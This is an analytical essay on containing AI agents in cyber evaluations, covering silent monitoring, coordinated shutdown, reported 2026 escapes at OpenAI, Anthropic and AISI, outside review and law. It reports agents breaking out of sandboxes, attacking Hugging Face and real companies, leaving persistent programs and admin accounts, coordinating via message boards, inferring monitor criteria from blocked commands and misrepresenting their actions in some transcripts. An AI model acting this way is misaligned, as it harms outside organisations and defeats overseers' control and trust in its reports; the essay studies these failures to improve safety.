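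METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because people can't read so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Simple rules, such as an alert for any connection to a public address, also work with that much data and don't depend on a model's judgement.

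### Silent monitoring

An agent that knows what its monitor looks for may avoid doing those things where the monitor can see them. It might also hide its capabilities, which would spoil the evaluation. Lu proposes silent monitoring, in which records of the agent's actions, tool calls and network traffic leave the sandbox through a one-way channel. The monitor sends its findings to human evaluators or authorised controls, never to the agent. For selected high-risk runs, Lu also suggests keeping more complete records and lowering the threshold for flagging anomalies.

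Blocking commands makes it harder to keep a monitor's criteria secret, because an agent whose command fails learns something about what the monitor looks for. Anthropic's live classifier limits this by ending the task at once, so the agent can't try a slightly different command. Other agents could still learn from the failed attempt if they had somewhere to leave notes for each other, as they did at OpenAI.

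The problem is worse in training, where a model that avoids detection may earn a higher score and so learn to do it again. Anthropic modified the version of its classifier used in its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. Testers can watch silently for longer and learn more if a strong outer boundary is in place; otherwise they have to block the agent early and accept that it may notice.

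### Stopping the work as well as the agent

Ending an agent's run may not stop the work it has set in motion. The agent may have delegated tasks to another agent, scheduled an action for the next day or started a program that runs by itself. It may also have saved instructions or changed settings that later affect other agents. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent would trigger the task.

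Lu's coordinated shutdown deals with this by keeping a record during the run of all the work that each agent starts or delegates and the permissions it uses. When a stopping condition occurs, a shutdown controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The order of these steps matters. In Lu's example, the controller has to disable the waiting task before it stops the agent. The agents must not be able to alter the records or the controller.

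OpenAI's clean-up shows how much a shutdown may have to cover. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had made. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version still in light use. It is now developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

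Even before this, some of the agents' work had remained in place after they stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the package proxy. The earlier agents had also put a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Ending every run on OpenAI's own computers would not have removed that program.

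A team that can stop a run may still be unable to stop the harm, because shutdown affects only what the tester controls. Lu warns that it can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has left the test. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

### The joint American guidance

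In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that covers much of this. It consists of ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance is meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, so it applies to cyber evaluations.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The event counts even if it affects no one outside. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. By these definitions, OpenAI had a control incident no later than 26 May, when its agents got onto the internet through the proxy.

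The agencies want organisations to settle in advance what counts as an incident and how severe it is. They recommend a written policy that sets out the response to each scenario, infrastructure to carry out that response automatically, and mechanisms to block or end an agent's activity quickly. Planning responses in advance would shorten the time needed to make a decision, which was the step that failed on 27 June. Drills would show whether the policy works and provide good evidence for a safety case, particularly if they included delegated and scheduled work. The agencies also ask for a channel through which outsiders, such as Hugging Face in July, can report incidents. Their advice to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work addresses the mistake OpenAI made when it restarted its evaluations on 7 July.

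According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. They also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. This makes good sense for restarting, but it could do harm when a project needs to be paused, because every minute spent briefing an executive delays the decision. OpenAI lets the staff it pages end an experiment themselves, which suits an emergency better.

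### How Anthropic changed its mind

If every other layer fails, the model might still choose to stop. In July, Anthropic had some reason to think its models usually would. It believed Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the simulation, which suggested that a model that knew they were real would have behaved well.

By the end of August, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its explanation: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In September it judged that the models' reasoning had been biased towards seeing the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied on Claude's own statements to make overly strong claims about what Claude believed.

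The change was based partly on resampling experiments. Researchers take the transcript of a real run, cut it off at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen and let the model continue from there. They repeat this many times to measure how often a particular piece of evidence changes what the model does.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system outside the task. When separate copies of the model reviewed each result from the run in isolation, they classified 79 per cent as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output clearly identified such signs for only 1 per cent of its actions.

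Stronger evidence that the systems were real affected Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. Researchers replayed the point where it was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent, roughly as often as before. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a line in the results stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

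Reminding the model of the rules worked well, but the effect weakened within three turns, and the full run had nearly 1,900 actions. When the last thing the model had read was an instruction to leave all other systems alone, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. When the instruction was three turns back, it stopped in only 40 per cent.

The internal research model stopped attacking once it recognised a real company, which made it look like the best example of restraint. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. In the other attempts it might have stopped later, but Anthropic can't tell how likely that was. A safety case that cited the original run as evidence of good behaviour would have relied mostly on luck.

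Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often in replays with added clues that nobody had authorised it. Accurate information about permission would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 often carried on despite the evidence.

### Good behaviour as a layer of protection

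Anthropic built a hacking exercise modelled on the Mythos 5 incident to test whether newer models behave better. The exercise had no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent.

The exercise was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, so the 30 per cent figure could be too high. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it was attacking real systems, so such statements are weak evidence that a model would stop if the systems were real. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

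Even at face value, the improvement is small for a safety barrier. It would cut the rate of harmful actions by a factor of just under three in runs that reach this situation. If ten such runs each had an independent 30 per cent chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one would be about 97 per cent.

OpenAI got a more hopeful result in preliminary experiments. When its models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, their tendency to attack infrastructure outside an ExploitGym task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its usual level. The instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed them and the software together, so the experiments don't show which of them mattered. OpenAI's model also had the rules from the start, whereas Anthropic's reminders came after Mythos 5 was on the internet. Testers should state the rules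 clearly and early, but neither result shows that a model will keep to them throughout a long run in which it can't complete its task.

Restraint also tends to fail when the other layers do. At Irregular, people believed the machines were offline, so no one closed the connection and the prompt included a false statement, which may have encouraged Claude to treat the real internet as part of the exercise. An unsolvable task gives an agent a reason both to probe the sandbox and to ignore the rules. Multiplying a model's rate of bad behaviour by the sandbox's failure rate would therefore greatly underestimate how often both fail together.

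AISI holds that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic wants Claude to behave appropriately when other layers fail, but believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These positions are compatible, because a developer can train for restraint without relying on it to claim that a model cannot get out. Restraint could count, cautiously, towards a separate claim about how much harm a breach would cause, if testers had measured it for that model under the conditions in which containment is likely to fail. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within its scope.

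## Who checks the argument, and what do governments require?

No law in force in early December 2026 requires a containment safety case, and no developer appears to have published one for outsiders to review. Outsiders have reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case of another kind and investigated some of the 2026 incidents. This work gives an idea of what a reviewer could find, how long a review would take and what a developer would have to reveal.

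### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

DeepMind's 2025 safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

In April 2026 Barrett and colleagues published a review that used Assurance 2.0, the method built around searching for defeaters. Six reviewers, working through the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of the method. The team had little access to DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the work began and could comment on a draft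 near the end. Otherwise, the team relied on published documents.

Each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it. The reviewers then checked its scope and logic, developed their own account of how the model could cause harm, assessed the test evidence and wrote three countercases.

Many of the faults the reviewers found were missing definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its paper, so they set their own threshold of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

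The reviewers' best objection is that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, but the losses from CrowdStrike's update exceed it, which is enough to undermine the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

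The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model had not shown top-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in use. DeepMind had listed some defeaters (reasons its argument might be wrong) but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

The reviewers are a little harsh on DeepMind. They judge its safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. Some of the material they found missing may exist inside the company. They also praise the case as unusually explicit, which partly explains why they could find so many faults in it.

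### What carries over to containment

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer give reviewers a model of the system and its surroundings. For a test environment, this would be a diagram of every machine, service and credential an agent might use. A reviewer with such a diagram of OpenAI's environment would probably have asked what the package proxy could connect to.

They also advise reviewers to work out the routes to harm for themselves before reading the developer's list. A reviewer who reads the list first will tend to check only the items on it, and in the 2026 incidents the trouble came from things the testers had left off.

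In one of their countercases, they argue that testing a product is never sufficient without evidence about the organisation that runs it. Nobody could have predicted from a break-out test of OpenAI's sandbox that staff would let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. Containment reviewers would therefore need to examine who can stop a run and whether those people have ever done so.

A single round of comments on a published paper took four person-months, whereas developers often want test results within days. The reviewers think closer contact with DeepMind would have saved effort by letting them reject the case early and ask for what was missing. Even so, nobody could review every evaluation this way. Lu's idea of reusing evidence about a shared environment might help, if the testers showed before each run that nothing had changed.

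### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside account of any of the incidents is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

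They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers. But they believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained improperly, although OpenAI had not put such a check in place. Keeping the answers off the internet would therefore not have removed the agents' motive for attacking.

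The investigators also found that roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented the agent's actions in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI had reported that no attempt it observed had altered its logs. Both can be true, because an unaltered log can still contain a misleading entry, but the investigators' finding is a defeater for any containment case that rests on transcripts alone.

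The limits on what the investigators could examine matter more for containment. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The study therefore describes how the agents behaved but gives little evidence about whether the rebuilt environment would contain them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

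OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from redactions it notes in the text. It also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls while drafting. Aviation accident investigators don't face this risk, because an airline can't decline an investigation.

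### Anthropic, AISI and the embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic announced an eight-week, extendable agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This access is far broader than the access at OpenAI. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December.

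UK AISI said in August that it planned to have METR review its own incident, and that the two were still settling the scope. No findings from that review seem to be public either. An independent view would be useful because AISI and Anthropic interpret the record differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

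Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It describes the aim of such work as closing the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company does. The Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

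These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's review of an earlier document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication, though the company requested no redactions. Such reviews can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

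OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), rejects the whole approach. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the companies it assesses and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses the social ties, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Anthropic has since given up its veto, which answers part of the complaint. The point about power still stands, because METR can publish a finding that a test environment is unsafe but can't order anyone to stop using it.

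### Auditing without publishing the plans

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published several months before the incidents, proposed a more formal system. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole organisation, including models that are only used internally, so it would include test environments, although the proposal is not specifically about them.

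They define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
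| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at OpenAI is hard to place on this scale. The investigators read raw transcripts, which suggests a higher level, but OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data, which suggests a lower one.

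Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as configuration drift. This is probably their most useful suggestion for containment. To keep auditors honest, they propose accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and might gain from more demand for them, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

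The system is supposed to resolve a conflict over disclosure. A convincing containment case has to describe the boundary, the permitted services and the remaining doubts, but those details would also help an attacker, which may be the model under test. According to METR, OpenAI's agents based their beliefs about the scorer on the published ExploitGym paper. They would presumably have used a published description of their sandbox too.

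Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers publish the argument and, where they must withhold evidence, state that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers. The public can then at least see which claims depend on withheld evidence.

How well this works depends on how much is hidden. In November the embedded team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up research, not the incidents. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Redaction categories that sound narrow can evidently cover a lot. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind them.

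*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, discusses technical ways round the problem. Its section on "secure evaluation infrastructure" is mostly about protecting a developer's secrets from its auditors, and much less about protecting outsiders from the model. Ideally, evaluations would be double-blind, so that the evaluator can't read the model's parameters and the developer can't see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. Casper and Mindermann report that suitable methods exist but that few people have put them into practice.

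A double-blind cyber evaluation would make containment failures harder to detect. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own transcripts, which it could not have done if the tests had been hidden from it. The evaluator would have to search the transcripts instead, or the evaluator and developer would need an alarm that reveals an escape without revealing the test.

### What European law asks

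The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It classes some general-purpose models, including the most capable, as posing "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

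A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Developers that sign it send the Commission a report on each model, with a detailed justification of why its systemic risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, but it covers the model's risks as a whole, and a developer could write one without analysing any particular test environment. The code's security measures concentrate on the theft of weights, including by a model that copies itself out, but weight theft was not what went wrong in 2026.

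Whether the Act applies to these tests is also disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests that went wrong. Based on the wording, they have a good case for models like OpenAI's research model, which was never going on the market.

There are arguments against applying the exemption. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and agents that break into Hugging Face are acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which seems to mean a deliberate trial, not an escape. A stronger argument is that the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. The exemption is also a weaker defence for any model that was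 already on sale.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. An investigation alone would not settle the legal question, and a court might have to.

### What American policy asks

The United States has no federal requirement to report on models used only inside a company, or on incidents involving them. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien focus their criticism on this gap. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework for models that a developer plans to release, and they want the government to clarify that it also applies when a developer starts using a model internally.

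Other arrangements also concern release. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department assess early versions of their models before public release. In June the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and a Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. None of these measures requires a developer to show that its test environment is closed.

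State laws come somewhat closer, because they require reports of certain incidents. But Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face breach probably fell below the thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. California's law, for example, requires a report of the loss of control of a model only if somebody is killed or injured. Even when a report is required, it would be little more than a summary.

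| Rule or arrangement | Binding? | What it asks about testing | Containment safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, though its reach over pre-release tests is in dispute | Test the model, reduce systemic risk, secure the model, report serious incidents | No |
| EU code of practice | For those who sign | Justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable | No, but the nearest equivalent |
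| Executive Order 14409 | No | Government access before a planned release | No |
| California, Illinois and New York laws | Yes | Report incidents above a high threshold | No |
| Joint American and Australian cyber guidance | No | Plan for, contain and respond to agents that get out | No |

Britain also relies on developers' agreement to let AISI test their models, which they can withdraw. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that this caused concern in the British government.

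Covino and colleagues recommend that the American government require safety cases for "high-stakes deployment". Depending on how legislators define deployment, that might again leave out tests of models that nobody intends to deploy. Their suggested questions for Congress are more relevant to testing. Congress would ask OpenAI what it did to secure the sandbox before testing began, and ask every developer how often in the past year a model acted outside its authorised boundary and how many of those events the developer disclosed.

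### Should an outside review be compulsory?

The organisations that a failed test could harm, such as Hugging Face, have no right to see the evidence that a sandbox is closed. The developer currently decides whether to invite a reviewer, and often what the reviewer may look at. A legal duty to allow review would take those decisions away from the developer, which has the strongest reason to limit scrutiny.

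It might also get developers to do simple things they already know how to do. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not help much without stronger incentives and accountability. The open connections at Irregular are an example, since a simple trial would probably have exposed them.

The first objections are cost and delay. For a large developer, paying for four person-months of reviewers' time is easier than waiting for the review. Delay can also make things less safe, because a developer that can't test a new model doesn't know what the model can do, and may already be using it internally. A rule that delayed tests but not internal use could leave everyone worse off.

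Requiring safety cases may also turn them into a paperwork exercise, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing, but they list the risk of it becoming "a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems to prevent. Testers who trusted an approved but empty containment case might monitor the AI system less closely.

There are also too few reviewers. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all turned to METR. A mandatory system would need many more organisations with the same skills, but most people with those skills work for the developers. Relying on one reviewer creates a common-cause failure, because any gap in METR's methods will affect its reviews of every company. At OpenAI, the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

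Another objection is that people talk less freely to an inspector who can punish them. OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions during a busy period and kept finding more data, but they might have been more guarded if a fine had depended on their answers. Aviation has a partial remedy that AI lacks. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which separates finding causes from assigning blame.

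These objections are strongest against requiring a full outside review before every test. They are much weaker against requiring someone other than the tester to confirm that the network is closed, which might take hours, and they have little force against compulsory reporting when a model gets out. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. A complete log would help the organisations affected. It would also provide enough recorded failures to tell whether the companies that write safety cases have fewer of them, which is evidence the older industries largely lacked.
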